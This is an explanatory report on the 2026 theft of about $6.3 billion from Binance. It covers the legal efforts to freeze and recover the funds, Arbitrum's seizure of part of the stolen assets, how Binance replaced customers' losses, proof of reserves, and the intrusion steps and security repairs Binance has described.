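A freezing order bars people from moving or disposing of assets while a court decides a dispute. The order in this case is capped at $6.5 billion, slightly more than Binance lost, so a defendant with $7 billion could still spend $500 million.

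The order is aimed at the alleged perpetrators, but it also requires 18 companies, including Circle and World Liberty Financial, to keep the stolen tokens frozen, according to CoinLab. Basis Desk puts their combined holdings at roughly $2.85 billion. If that figure is right, Tether is almost certainly one of the 18, since it froze well over half of the total.

These companies are easier to reach than the thieves because they have offices and licences. A court can punish a company within its jurisdiction for contempt if it knowingly disobeys an order. The court can also order a company to disclose information, such as the name of a customer who deposited stolen coins, which could be more useful than a freeze when the coins have already moved.

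#### Whether other countries will enforce it

The ADGM courts only recently settled that they can make worldwide freezing orders. HSF Kramer's *ADGM courts decide they have jurisdiction to issue worldwide freezing orders* explains the 2025 case, *A17 v B17*. An Abu Dhabi company had won $149 million in a London arbitration and obtained a freezing order against two Cypriot companies. They challenged the court's power to grant it, but Justice Sir Andrew Smith ruled that the court had express power to make such orders in support of enforcement.

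According to ADGM's summary, the judgment also dealt with "Chabra jurisdiction", which lets a court freeze assets held by someone who isn't accused of wrongdoing. The 18 companies are in much the same position. But A17 already had an award against named companies, whereas Binance is pursuing thieves it may never identify, so the earlier ruling doesn't resolve every possible objection.

The Abu Dhabi court's worldwide freezing order covers assets in any country, but the court's power to enforce it is more limited. ATB Legal's *Enforcement of ADGM Worldwide Freezing Orders Outside the ADGM Jurisdiction* (2026) warns that the effectiveness of these orders often depends on whether courts elsewhere recognise them or issue matching ones. Circle is an American company, and a US court has already restrained the USDC it froze. Both courts want the tokens to stay where they are for now, but their orders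 could conflict if Abu Dhabi told Circle to pay Binance before the US case was over. The Abu Dhabi order may therefore matter more for the other $1.7 billion or so, most of which is USDT.

#### Serving notice on a wallet

Binance doesn't know who holds the keys to the unfrozen assets, so its lawyers couldn't deliver the court papers in the usual way. The court let them give notice on the blockchain instead. Halvorsen (2026) reported in *Binance wins $6.5B worldwide freeze served on the blockchain* that they served about 26,000 addresses. This kind of notice is usually a tiny payment with a short message or a link to the documents. Anyone can see it, including whoever controls the address.

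Notice matters because a court is reluctant to bind people who have had no chance to object, and it generally can't punish someone for breaking an order they didn't know about. Some of the addresses may belong to traders who received stolen coins innocently, and the notice gives them a chance to come forward. The notice also makes it harder for a later buyer to claim ignorance. For example, an exchange that accepts bitcoin from an address with a court notice attached would have trouble justifying its failure to ask about the coins.

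The notices won't deter a launderer who doesn't intend to obey a court, and like the FBI's list of addresses, they go out of date when the coins move. Binance's list was still fairly thorough. Elliptic counted just over 27,000 wallets linked to the theft on 20 November. Radar Digital's *Binance obtains US$ 6.5 billion court order via blockchain* (2026) describes 192 types of assets on 11 networks. Elliptic had seen the stolen money on at least 16 networks, so the lawyers may have missed some of the newer addresses.

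Thompson reported on 2 December that Binance was using bitcoin transactions to give notice about the stolen bitcoin as well. The order could stop an exchange from cashing out those coins, or support a claim against a broker the police identify.

#### The hearing on 1 December

Courts often grant freezing orders after hearing only one side, because a warning would give the defendant time to move the money. At a later hearing, the defendant and anyone else affected can object, and the judge decides whether to continue the order. The ADGM court scheduled this hearing for 1 December.

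The outcome of the hearing on the injunction's status is unclear. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026), published on 3 December, mentions the hearing but not its outcome. Thompson's article suggests that the injunction was still in force the day after the hearing, though the court may not have ruled by then.

Even a ruling for Binance might only have kept the assets frozen. Basis Desk presents the order as the legal framework the issuers had demanded, but an order to hold tokens doesn't authorise anyone to hand them over. To get them back, Binance would need a further order or a court-approved agreement with the holders.

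### The Arbitrum transfer

Arbitrum One's Security Council can move assets without the owner's key because, in an emergency, it can change the network's core software without waiting for a public vote. About four hours after the theft began, the council used this power to take 8,425.997 ether and 74,559,805.2 ARB, Arbitrum's own token, from the thieves' address.

The council did this through the Inbox, a contract on Ethereum that passes transactions to Arbitrum. Normally, a transaction needs a signature to show that it comes from whoever controls the sending address. The council temporarily upgraded the Inbox to let the council submit transactions from the thieves' address without one, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). The council sent the assets to a protected address and then restored the original contract.

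At the prices in that article, from 2 November, the ether was worth $19.0 million and the ARB $11.7 million, for a total of $30.7 million. At slightly earlier prices of about $2,325 for ether and $0.164 for ARB, the total was about $32 million. By 3 December, the price of ether had fallen to $1,579, and the frozen ether was worth only $13.3 million. Frozen stablecoins, by contrast, should still be worth a dollar each when a court releases them.

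#### Why Binance needs a vote

The council could stop the theft on its own, but releasing the assets requires a vote of ArbitrumDAO, which consists of ARB holders and the delegates who vote for them. On 5 November Binance asked the DAO to send the assets to an address it controls. The proposal would repeat most of what the council did by upgrading the Inbox, moving the assets and removing the new function. The council therefore seems to have the technical means to return the assets itself, but it lacks the authority.

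品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) describes a process of about 49 days, with a week of discussion, a week-long preliminary poll, a two-week binding vote, and then about 18 days of waiting periods and confirmations. The quorum for this kind of proposal is half of the delegated tokens that can vote, with a minimum of 150 million ARB. The frozen ARB is about half of that minimum, so the thieves could have had considerable influence over the network if they had kept the tokens and been able to vote with them.

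To protect those who help it, Binance has offered to have three of its companies cover any legal claims against the Arbitrum Foundation, the development company Offchain Labs and the council's members, with no upper limit. This promise would be expensive only if someone else had a good claim to the assets, so it suggests that Binance is confident it owns them. The proposal would pause if a court order restricted the transfer. Binance's own Abu Dhabi order might do this, but Binance could presumably ask the court for an exception.

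According to CoinLab, the proposal had 160.6 million ARB votes in favour by 2 December, enough to meet the quorum. Voting was due to close on 4 December. If the proposal passes, the delay of at least 18 days means Binance can't receive the assets before about 22 December.

#### Are the assets already "recovered"?

Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, describes the council as having recovered the money, while CoinLab calls the assets frozen. "Frozen" is the better word until Binance controls the assets, because the DAO could still refuse to release them. Brooks has a point, though, because the council did more than Tether or Circle did when they blocked their tokens. It took the assets out of the thieves' address, so the thieves can no longer move them with their key.

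Brooks also objects more broadly that if a small group can move a thief's assets without a key, it can do the same to anyone else, which is hard to reconcile with calling the network decentralised. The council's defenders can point out that it acted in public and that other users' funds were reportedly unaffected. The required vote also stops the council from deciding alone who gets the money. But the vote comes after the seizure, so an innocent user could still lose access to their assets in the meantime.

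### How much has come back

Recovery times varied widely after earlier thefts. KuCoin recovered roughly $236 million, or 84% of its 2020 loss, within weeks, while Multichain's liquidators were still pursuing $63 million in frozen USDC about two years after that theft.

Binance can't match KuCoin's 84% recovery with the frozen assets alone, since they amount to only about 45% of its loss. Matching it would take about $5.3 billion. Multichain is probably the better guide to how long recovering the frozen USDC could take, since in both cases Circle froze the tokens and the owner then had to wait for a court. Binance does have some advantages, as US prosecutors filed for forfeiture less than four weeks after the theft and Circle has already agreed on a way to replace the tokens.

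As of early December, no one had published how much had been returned to Binance. The Justice Department's combined total of more than $2.9 billion would be accurate even if nothing had been returned. If the 18 companies in the Abu Dhabi case still held $2.85 billion in mid-November, as Basis Desk reported, little of that total can have reached Binance by then. However, Binance had published the same $2.85 billion figure on 3 November, so Basis Desk may have repeated an old number.

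## Covering customers' losses

Binance set out to replace everything the thieves had taken, so its customers didn't have to wait for courts or issuers to return the frozen assets. It promised this within hours and had covered the most widely held tokens within two days. Outsiders can check parts of this account, but much of it relies on Binance's own figures.

### Closing and reopening withdrawals

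Binance suspended withdrawals on the evening of 29 October. In a notice at 02:23 the next morning, it promised to use SAFU, its emergency reserve for customers, and company funds to cover all losses, and said "User funds are safe." At that point, this could only mean that Binance intended to cover the losses. Its wallets were short by about $6.3 billion and SAFU was meant to hold about $1 billion, so the promise depended on whether the company had enough money to cover the rest.

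Binance's two chief executives repeated that the exchange would "absorb the financial impact of these stolen funds", EconoTimes reported. That wording covers the stolen assets, but not what customers may have lost because they couldn't access their money. For example, a trader who needed to move collateral to another exchange that weekend could have lost a position there, even though Binance later honoured every balance.

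Reports differ on whether deposits stopped too, because Binance's own statements conflict. Its 02:23 notice announced a suspension of both deposits and withdrawals, which Combs (2026) had already reported in *Binance investigating potential security issue, freezes deposits and withdrawals*. But according to EconoTimes, a later Binance service update described deposits as unaffected, and by 12:17 UTC on 30 October EconoTimes was reporting that they were available. Binance probably either closed deposits as a precaution and reopened them within hours, or announced a closure that it never fully carried out. In either case, deposits can't have been closed for more than about 16 hours. A brief closure would have made sense, since the thieves controlled one of Binance's Ethereum wallets until 00:10 UTC.

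On 30 October Binance's estimate of the remaining wait went from 48 hours to 45 and then 34. Withdrawals began to reopen on Sunday 1 November, the day it had announced in advance. (Lacsina, in *After a $6.3 billion hack, Binance's emergency fund is only half full*, gives 2 November, but a Binance spokesperson gave the 1st.)

Some customers waited much longer. Withdrawals of six tokens, including litecoin, were still closed on 6 November, and Binance aimed to restore them on the 13th (Smith, 2026, *Binance Targets Nov. 13 Withdrawal Restart for Six Tokens*). Smith links the delay to security checks. A shortage of tokens could also have kept some of these withdrawals closed, though probably not litecoin's, since litecoin is easy to buy. A customer in a hurry could presumably have sold their litecoin on Binance and withdrawn something else, but they would have paid a trading fee and sold when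 they hadn't planned to. Binance didn't announce that it had finished work on its withdrawal systems until 26 November, four weeks after the theft. Even then a few networks were unavailable, which Binance attributed to routine maintenance.

### Replacing the tokens

By the afternoon of 30 October Binance had earmarked more than $6.34 billion for the losses. It already held $5 billion of that in the affected tokens, so it needed to buy the rest:

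$6.34 billion − $5.00 billion = $1.34 billion

Binance needed the same kinds of tokens the thieves had taken, because it owes its customers tokens, not dollars. Suppose an exchange loses 100 bitcoin when the price is $70,000 and sets aside $7 million in cash. If the price rises to $80,000, the 100 bitcoin it owes cost $8 million, and it is $1 million short. If the price falls, it makes a profit. Holding cash is therefore a bet that the price will fall. The exchange also can't give dollars to a customer who asks to withdraw bitcoin.

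The price of bitcoin fell from $77,784 on 2 November to $54,341 on 3 December, so waiting until December to buy back the 18,270 stolen bitcoin would have saved Binance about $430 million. But Binance couldn't have known this at the time, and if prices had risen by as much, the missing tokens would have become far more expensive just when customers were most worried about getting them.

Binance's customers trade an average of $95 billion a day in crypto and derivatives, so the exchange would have had little trouble buying $1.34 billion of bitcoin. Smaller tokens are harder to buy in bulk because a large order in a thinly traded token pushes up its price, as the thieves' rush into ether had done. Sellers who know that Binance has to buy can also ask for more. Binance therefore bought some of the tokens privately, through over-the-counter dealers.

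#### Conflicting progress reports

| Date of report | Share of the loss replaced | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October | About 80% | Binance notice |
| 31 October | 90% | Binance notice |
| 3 November, midday | 95% | EconoTimes |
| 3 November, evening | 98%, as of 31 October | EconoTimes |
| 13 November | Reserves refilled | Basis Desk |

Binance probably had to buy almost no tokens to cover the first 80%. It already had $5 billion in tokens, or 79% of the $6.34 billion, and could simply assign them to customers.

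Binance (2026) raised the figure to 90% in its notice of 31 October and listed ten tokens that it again held in full, including bitcoin, ether, USDT, USDC, BNB and XRP. It would have needed about $700 million more to get from $5 billion to 90%. The missing 10%, about $630 million, was in less liquid tokens.

Binance's figures conflict. On 3 November, EconoTimes' *Binance Records $4.72 Billion in Net Withdrawals After Reopening* (2026) gave Binance's figure as 95%. Less than seven hours later, EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reported Binance's statement that it had already reached 98% on 31 October. If so, the 95% figure was three days out of date when Binance gave it.

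The SAFU money may explain the difference. On 31 October Binance took about $580 million in bitcoin out of the fund to pay for the last 10%. That is 9% of the loss, so adding it to the 90% gives roughly 99%. The 98% figure may include all the money that had left the fund, and the 95% figure only the tokens Binance had bought with it. Binance hasn't explained the discrepancy, and the 98% is best read as money committed by 31 October. Customers waiting to withdraw one of the smaller tokens still needed Binance to buy it.

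Basis Desk's *Binance Covers $6.3B Exploit, Awaits ZK Reserves Proof* (2026) reported on 13 November that Binance had refilled its reserves. Co-chief executive Richard Teng told the news site CoinDesk on 2 December that the exchange had replaced customers' lost assets.

### Where the money came from

Binance named three sources of money to cover customers' losses: SAFU, its futures insurance fund and its corporate treasury. Only SAFU's contribution is publicly known. *Binance SAFU Fund Is Half Spent After the Hack* (Stone, 2026) reports that 7,499 bitcoin left SAFU's wallet on 31 October, which anyone can check because Binance publishes the wallet's address. The other two sources must have supplied the remaining $5.76 billion or so, about 91% of the total, and the treasury probably paid most of it.

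Futures traders bet on prices with more money than they have deposited, so their losses can exceed their deposits. When that happens, the futures insurance fund pays the traders on the winning side. If the fund runs out, the exchange closes some of the winners' positions early to limit what it owes, a process called auto-deleveraging. A smaller fund makes this more likely in a crash. Binance says that it took only the excess above the level its own rules require, and that it adds company money whenever the fund drops below that level. By 3 November it hadn't disclosed how much it took, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *数据显示：币安已动用一半SAFU比特币，价值约5.8亿美元* (2026). The fund's balance is public and updated daily, so an outsider could estimate the amount by comparing the balances before and after, although ordinary gains and losses would make the estimate less precise.

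#### SAFU is still half full

Binance set up SAFU in July 2018 and funded it with a share of its trading fees. In February 2026 it finished converting the fund, then worth about $1 billion, from stablecoins into 15,000 bitcoin. The withdrawal on 31 October left just over 7,500 bitcoin, then worth about $580 million.

If a fall in the price of bitcoin takes the fund's value below $800 million, Binance's rule is to restore it to $1 billion. 中财网 points out that the rule doesn't apply when Binance spends the money. Binance has separately promised to bring SAFU back to about $1 billion but has given no date, and *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* (Brooks, 2026) also found no timetable. By 3 December the fund held $500 million in USDC, according to Lacsina.

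The fund therefore went back into a stablecoin at some point in November. This was sensible, because an emergency fund held in bitcoin shrinks when the crypto market falls, which is a likely time for an exchange to need it. Dollar stablecoins avoid this problem, though they leave the fund dependent on Circle. The timing was also lucky, since 7,500 bitcoin would have been worth only about $408 million on 3 December.

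At its current size, SAFU could cover a theft like the one from Bitget in September, but only about a third of the Bybit loss. Some of the fund also counts towards the capital Binance must hold under Abu Dhabi Global Market rules, so the exchange may not be free to spend all of it.

Binance found more than $5 billion in a few days, so it is odd that it left a $500 million gap open for over a month. It may be keeping cash available while customers are nervous, or waiting to see how much of the frozen money comes back. The delay is weak evidence of financial strain, but it qualifies the promise that users would bear none of the cost. SAFU and the futures fund both exist to protect customers, so while the funds are smaller than before, customers carry more of the risk of another large loss, even though their balances lost nothing in this one.

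### What a proof of reserves can show

Binance's main evidence that it has covered the shortfall is its proof of reserves, which compares what the exchange holds with what it owes its customers. The exchange picks a moment and lists its wallets, whose balances anyone can look up on a blockchain. It is harder to show how much it owes without publishing every customer's account.

The exchange lets customers check that it included their balances by using hashes, short strings that software calculates from data and that change completely if the data changes at all. It calculates a hash of each customer's balance, combines the hashes in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until a single hash remains, which it publishes. It gives each customer the few intermediate hashes needed to repeat the calculation from their own balance. If the result matches the published hash, the exchange included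 that balance.

An exchange could still understate what it owes by inventing a customer with a negative balance. Suppose it owes three customers 5, 3 and 2 bitcoin, or 10 in all. Adding a fake customer with a balance of −4 would lower the total to 6, yet each real customer would find their own balance correctly included. The exchange can rule this out with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the total is correct and no account is below zero, without revealing anyone's balance.

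Until that proof is available, outsiders can see what is in the wallets but have to trust the exchange about what it owes. Binance took a snapshot at 00:00 UTC on 31 October, said the full proof would need 40 to 50 hours of computing, and expected to publish it by 3 November. Fifty hours from the snapshot would have been early on 2 November, so computing time alone can't explain a longer delay unless the computing started late. Daodu (2026) still described the exchange's most important proof as unverifiable on 5 November, in *Binance Has Replaced 98% of the Hacked Coins*. Binance published newer reserve figures on 13 November, but customers still couldn't check their own balances against them.

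According to the 13 November figures, Binance held 104.3% of the USDT it owed customers, a surplus of 1.06 billion. That implies customer balances of about 24.7 billion USDT and holdings of about 25.7 billion. Tether froze about 1.77 billion USDT on the night of the theft, which is more than the surplus. If Binance were counting those tokens as its own, its usable USDT would cover only about 97% of customers' balances. There's no sign that it does, and it excluded frozen assets from the money it earmarked for the losses. Outsiders can check this using a published list of wallets.

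#### Debts and the missing audit

Even a complete proof of reserves leaves out what an exchange owes to anyone other than its customers, including loans, taxes, unpaid bills and legal claims. Suppose an exchange owes its customers $100 and holds $104, including $10 borrowed from a bank. Its proof shows reserves of 104%, but it owes $110 in total, so it is insolvent unless it has other assets worth at least $6. The proof also covers a single moment, so an exchange could borrow coins the day before and return them the day after.

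This limitation matters because Binance replaced billions of dollars' worth of tokens in days, and a good reserve ratio would look the same whether the money came from past profits or a loan. None of the reports suggests that Binance borrowed it, and Teng has insisted that the company is strong enough to absorb the loss. Checking that claim would require audited accounts that list its debts as well as its assets. The outside security firms that Binance has since hired are examining its systems, not its finances.

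The evidence for Binance's claim is uneven. The SAFU payment is public, and outsiders could see much of what Binance held in the major tokens. The percentages replaced come from Binance itself, and EconoTimes cites no auditor for them. Lacsina reported on 3 December that Binance had released an updated reserve report, but did not say whether customers could use it to verify their own balances. Binance very likely replaced most of the stolen assets and has likely now replaced all of them, but how much this weakened the company is much less certain.

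### How customers reacted

Customers took out $4.72 billion more than they put in during roughly the first two days after withdrawals reopened. Binance said this was about 3% of the assets on its platform, which implies a total of around $157 billion. It also reported $2.7 billion in deposits since the Sunday. If both figures cover the same period, customers withdrew about $7.4 billion, more than the $6.3 billion stolen.

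Teng told a conference in Hong Kong on 3 November that deposits and withdrawals were close to their usual levels. Tim Sun, a researcher at the crypto company HashKey Group, also saw no broad rush to leave. Other exchanges received money at the same time, but nobody could establish how much of it came from Binance customers. The figures support Sun's view, at least for those two days, but they don't include customers whose tokens were still unavailable or people who left later in the month.

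Binance's ability to pay $4.72 billion was reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the exchange had replaced the stolen funds. The theft took about 4% of the assets on the platform. Even if Binance had replaced nothing, it would still have held around $150 billion for its other customers and could have paid out $4.72 billion many times over, provided it could move coins from offline storage quickly enough.

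An unfilled gap becomes more dangerous as customers withdraw, because it grows as a share of what the exchange still owes. Suppose an exchange owes $100 and holds $96. After customers withdraw $50, it owes $50 and holds $46, so its coverage has dropped from 96% to 92%. The first customers to leave are paid in full, and the whole shortage falls on those who stay. Anyone who doubts the exchange therefore has a reason to leave early, which explains why Binance hurried to show that it had replaced the tokens. The promise on the first night may have done as much to prevent a run as the purchases that followed.

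### Crypto prices

Prices fell a long way over the following month, mostly well after the theft. Ether fell 2% to 4%, from about $2,300 to $2,350 on the night of 29 October to about $2,260 on 2 November. Basis Desk reported the first bitcoin price below, and the others come from the headers of news pages.

| Date | Bitcoin price | Change since 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November | $77,784 | – |
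| 6 November | $75,576 | −3% |
| 13 November | $69,397 | −11% |
| 3 December | $54,341 | −30% |

The theft poorly explains bitcoin's 30% fall, which sped up weeks later, after Binance had reopened and replaced most of the tokens. Other markets were also falling. On 5 November the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was down more than 4% during the day, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 was down 6%. None of the reports on Binance's recovery attributes bitcoin's later fall to the theft.

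BNB, a token closely tied to Binance's business, should be a better measure of confidence in the exchange. It fell 6.5% in a day to $525.57 on 3 December. Bitcoin fell 8.8% over the same period, so traders weren't singling out BNB that day. Both tokens respond to the wider market, so isolating the effect of the theft would require comparing their price changes from just before 29 October to just after it.

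### Follow-up scams

Criminals often pose as a hacked company's staff and contact its customers. They may offer a refund and ask for a password, or charge a fee to release money that doesn't exist. On 30 October Stone advised Binance customers not to act on any message about the theft, refunds or reopened withdrawals, and to check only inside the app. Binance also told customers to rely on its official channels.

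The theft hadn't changed customers' balances, so once Binance had replaced the tokens, customers had nothing to claim. A message asking them to register for compensation for stolen coins was almost certainly a scam.

Binance's lawyers added to the confusion in November when they sent court notices to blockchain addresses, because scammers also send tiny unexpected payments with messages or links. An innocent trader would have had good reason to distrust a notice, but could have missed the chance to object by ignoring a real one. Looking up the case on the court's own website would be safer than following the link.

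## Finding the cause and repairing the systems

Binance couldn't safely put billions of dollars back into its hot wallets until it knew how the thieves had got in. In less than five days, its explanation grew from one compromised laptop to a campaign lasting several months. Outsiders can check the transfers of 29 October on public blockchains, but they depend almost entirely on Binance for information about the break-in.

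### How the explanation changed

About six hours after the first transfers, Binance suspected that an attacker had used a DevOps engineer's laptop to reach a service container and submit withdrawals from there, according to its notice of 30 October. DevOps engineers maintain the systems that run a company's software, and a container is a package that holds a program and whatever it needs to run.

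By early on 31 October, investigators were also examining vulnerabilities in Binance's systems but hadn't confirmed that the attackers had used any of them, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probe Covers New Vulnerabilities in Systems and Compromised Computer* (2026). Greig reported that Binance then acknowledged "additional points of breach". On 3 November, about two days late, Binance published findings that traced the attack back to June. Teng now denied that "one mistake or one breach" had caused the theft, according to Greig's *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (2026).

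The first explanation was probably incomplete rather than wrong. In the later account, the attackers found a credential on a wallet engineer's computer that could be used to deploy containers, which would match the laptop and container mentioned in the first notice. If so, Binance first identified one of the last steps before the theft and then worked backwards.

TRM Labs had also worked out part of the cause from the transfers alone. By 31 October it thought the attacker might have been able to trigger approvals through Binance's signing systems, EconoTimes reported. Binance's findings confirmed this three days later.

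### The steps Binance has described

In June, an engineer working on Binance's wallet infrastructure searched online for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded an altered installer for Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other software. Binance's security team noticed something unusual, replaced the computer and changed the related credentials. But the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and who else was on the team.

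In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a legitimate job site, where his profile mentioned his work at Binance. The engineer had a live video interview with a supposed human resources representative, who shared a social media account containing personal photos and videos. A second interviewer claimed to run the company, which didn't exist. The engineer then downloaded a coding assignment to his work computer, and when he set it up, it ran malicious code that Binance's security software didn't detect.

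On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and Binance's internal AI tools to reach two wallet engineers' devices, according to EconoTimes. They found the deployment credential on one of the devices. By 29 October, they had reached the wallet-signing service. Binance hasn't explained exactly how the AI tools helped or how the attackers got from the credential to the signing service. It is keeping some details confidential so that other attackers can't use them.

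The fake job interview in the headline of Constantin (2026), *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, only got the attackers onto one engineer's computer. They needed several more steps to reach the wallets.

The June incident's contribution is less clear. The attackers could have found the second engineer through his public job profile without knowing anything about the first. What they learned in June may have been more useful in October, when they had to work out which colleagues' computers would lead to the wallets. Binance's findings don't establish that they used it this way.

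Binance also reported preventing 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026. If it faced 58 similar attempts and had an independent 98% chance of stopping each one, its chance of stopping them all would be 0.98⁵⁸, or about 31%. A large exchange therefore has to plan for an attacker getting onto an employee's computer and build the systems behind it to limit the damage.

### What the missing traces leave uncertain

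The attackers removed traces of the September break-in, and Teng described a "self-destruct mechanism" that destroyed their tools as they went. They couldn't delete the blockchain records, so the transfers from 20:05 UTC on 29 October are well documented. The interviews probably left some evidence, such as messages on the job site and the engineer's memory of the conversations. The attackers' movements inside Binance's network are harder to establish, because investigators may have to reconstruct them from whatever logs survived.

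Missing evidence makes it harder to rule out other compromised computers. It also weakens Binance's statement that it found no sign of a leaked wallet key, since an attacker who stole a key might have deleted the evidence. The thieves' behaviour still suggests that no key leaked. If they had held the complete keys, they wouldn't have needed the signing service, and they could have kept taking money after Binance cut off their access, but Binance observed no unauthorised transfers after 23:56.

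Kathryn Westmore of UK Finance, a British banking trade body, told Radcliffe that nobody yet knew what personal data, if any, the attackers had accessed from customers. Westmore also suggested that customers' own device security would have affected whether the thieves targeted their wallets. That doesn't fit Binance's account, in which the thieves took assets from the exchange's own wallets, so customers were equally exposed however secure their devices were.

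Binance has an interest in calling the attack "highly sophisticated", because that makes its failure look more excusable. The combination of steps was sophisticated, but the fake job and the infected download weren't new. Greig notes that the methods resemble those used in dozens of North Korean attacks over the previous five years.

### What the repairs would have prevented

Binance has reported repairs for each part of the attack, mostly without much detail.

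| Step | Reported repair | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| June: altered installer | Replaced the computer and changed credentials at the time; later tightened device controls | The attackers keep what they learned about staff |
| September: coding assignment | Replaced the computer and ran enhanced scans | Scans can miss new malicious code |
| 20 October: access through AI tools | Rebuilt the tools and replaced the wallet engineers' devices | Rebuilt tools may still have too much access |
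| 20 October: deployment credential | Disabled the credentials involved | Other devices may hold similar credentials |
| 29 October: signing service | Rebuilt the wallet system and strengthened its risk controls | Binance hasn't described the new controls |

Tighter device controls that stopped engineers from running unapproved software could have blocked both the June installer and the September assignment. They would also slow ordinary work, because engineers constantly install and test new programs. An exchange could instead give engineers a separate computer for unfamiliar code, with no connection to internal systems. An engineer might still run such code on a work computer, so the exchange would also need to limit what work computers can reach.

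Replacing computers and disabling credentials removes the attackers' known routes back in. Binance had done much the same in June, which was sensible and may well have stopped that intrusion, but the attackers returned through someone else three months later.

The deployment credential would have been less useful to the attackers if it had expired quickly or required a second person's approval. They reached the wallet engineers' devices nine days before the theft. A credential that lasted a few hours would have forced them to act sooner or keep stealing new ones, giving Binance more chances to notice. Short-lived credentials do interrupt engineers' work, particularly during urgent fixes at night.

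Rebuilding the AI tools should remove anything the attackers planted in them. But to keep attackers from moving between computers the same way again, Binance would also have to restrict which systems the tools can reach and whose permissions they use. It hasn't published what it changed.

The signing service matters most, because the funds couldn't be moved without it. It signed transfers that hadn't gone through the normal withdrawal process. If it had independently matched each request to an approved customer withdrawal or a planned internal transfer, it could have rejected the thieves' requests even though their credentials were valid. This check would need to run on a separate system, or an attacker who controlled the signing service might be able to switch the check off.

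Binance is also reviewing its "signing policy coverage", meaning which kinds of requests its rules apply to. This suggests the old rules may not have covered the Ethereum permissions the thieves obtained. Granting such a permission doesn't move money, so a rule based only on the size of transfers could let it through.

#### Detection came before most of the loss

Binance has expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour. Better detection might have caught the attackers in September or October, but on the night of the theft, staff received an alert about large transfers fairly early, when nearly $400 million had left. The thieves then took about $1.4 billion in bitcoin, followed by about $4.5 billion more, mostly through Ethereum.

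About 94% of the loss came after the alert. The XRP transfers ended at 20:09, the bitcoin left at about 20:20 and the main sweep came at 20:24, so staff had at most 15 minutes to understand the alert and stop the remaining transfers. People can't reliably respond that quickly, but an automatic shutdown of the signing service might have saved billions of dollars.

Acting on the alert might not have saved everything. TRM found that the thieves had 50 Ethereum authorisations signed in advance, but it isn't clear whether they obtained them before or after the alert. If the thieves already had them by then, Binance would also have needed a fast way to cancel them on the blockchain. Preparing and practising that procedure beforehand would have helped, but most of the money left so quickly that cancelling the authorisations within an hour would still have been too late to save it.

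Automatic shutdowns also stop legitimate withdrawals. If the alarm is too sensitive, customers lose access to their money every time somebody makes an unusually large transfer. An exchange could reduce this problem by first pausing only the affected wallets, then shutting down the whole signing service if several wallets show unusual activity at once.

### Smaller wallets, limits and second approvals

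The simplest way to limit a hot-wallet theft is to keep less money in hot wallets. After thieves took 7,000 bitcoin from Binance in 2019, the exchange said it had lost only 2% of its bitcoin because the coins in its offline cold wallets were safe (Bonderud, 2019). The thieves had bundled 44 transactions together, and Binance's alarms went off but didn't stop the withdrawal.

The 2026 theft took about 4% of the assets on the platform. That is still a small share, but the platform has grown so large that it came to over $6 billion. A dollar limit on hot wallets would therefore protect Binance better than a percentage limit, which lets the amount at risk grow with the business.

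A low limit on hot wallets would require frequent refills on busy days. With $1 billion in its hot wallets, Binance would have had to refill them at least four times to meet the $4.72 billion of net withdrawals in the two days after it reopened, even if every deposit were immediately available for other customers' withdrawals. Each refill from cold storage takes time, usually needs several people, and gives attackers another opportunity to interfere, as they did at Bybit.

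A limit on how fast money can leave would cause less delay. Customers probably withdrew about $7.4 billion gross over those two days, an average of $154 million an hour. Binance could have set a limit of $500 million an hour across all its hot wallets, more than three times that average, and required separate approval for anything above it. In the first hour, the thieves could then have taken only about a twelfth of what they actually took. By the end of that hour, staff would have had the alert for at least 45 minutes.

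The limit would matter most to customers during a market crash, when many want to withdraw at once and a delay could cost them money. It would need to cover permissions as well as transfers.

With independent approval, a second person or system would have to approve each large request before it is signed. People can't check every withdrawal at an exchange of this size, but they could check the few that would nearly empty a wallet or send a huge sum to a new address. This might delay a $50 million withdrawal by half an hour, but wouldn't noticeably delay one of $500.

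Second approvals work only if approvers can see what they are really approving, which the signers at Bybit evidently couldn't. Each approver therefore needs a separate device that independently decodes the transaction, and enough time to question anything odd. If staff have to approve hundreds of requests an hour, they will probably start approving them without checking.

In November, checks on Binance's wallet systems were already delaying withdrawals of six tokens, which Smith reported included HYPE and INJ. Reopening withdrawals sooner would have helped customers who held those tokens, but Binance would have had to rely on systems it hadn't finished checking.

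### The outside review

Reports on 3 November differed on whether Binance had already hired an outside reviewer. Greig wrote that it had hired a security company to check its findings and recommend further action. EconoTimes described only a plan to invite independent experts, without a timetable. Binance itself said it was "engaging" security firms, which could mean either.

Binance (2026) named three firms on 23 November: Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains. Mandiant, owned by Google, investigates major cyberattacks, and SlowMist specialises in blockchain security. Verichains, a Vietnamese company, will conduct a "comprehensive independent security review", according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnamese cybersecurity firm selected to review Binance security after $6.3bn heist* (2026).

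The reviews will validate Binance's current security infrastructure and assess how well prepared it is for the future, according to iProUP's *Binance contrata a Mandiant, SlowMist y Verichains para otra revisión de seguridad* (2026). *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) also describes reviews of the exchange's security procedures. Reviewers could find the rebuilt systems sound without establishing what happened in October or confirming Binance's account of how the attackers got in.

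iProUP calls it "another" review, so a separate examination of the incident may already be under way, perhaps by the company Greig mentioned. If not, the scope has narrowed since 3 November, when Binance said its findings would get further independent review.

None of the three firms appears to have published findings by early December, less than two weeks after the announcement, so for now the only account of the repairs is Binance's own. Bybit released preliminary reports from two outside firms, one of them Verichains, within a week of its theft. A slower investigation is reasonable for Binance because the intrusion lasted longer and the attackers destroyed more evidence.

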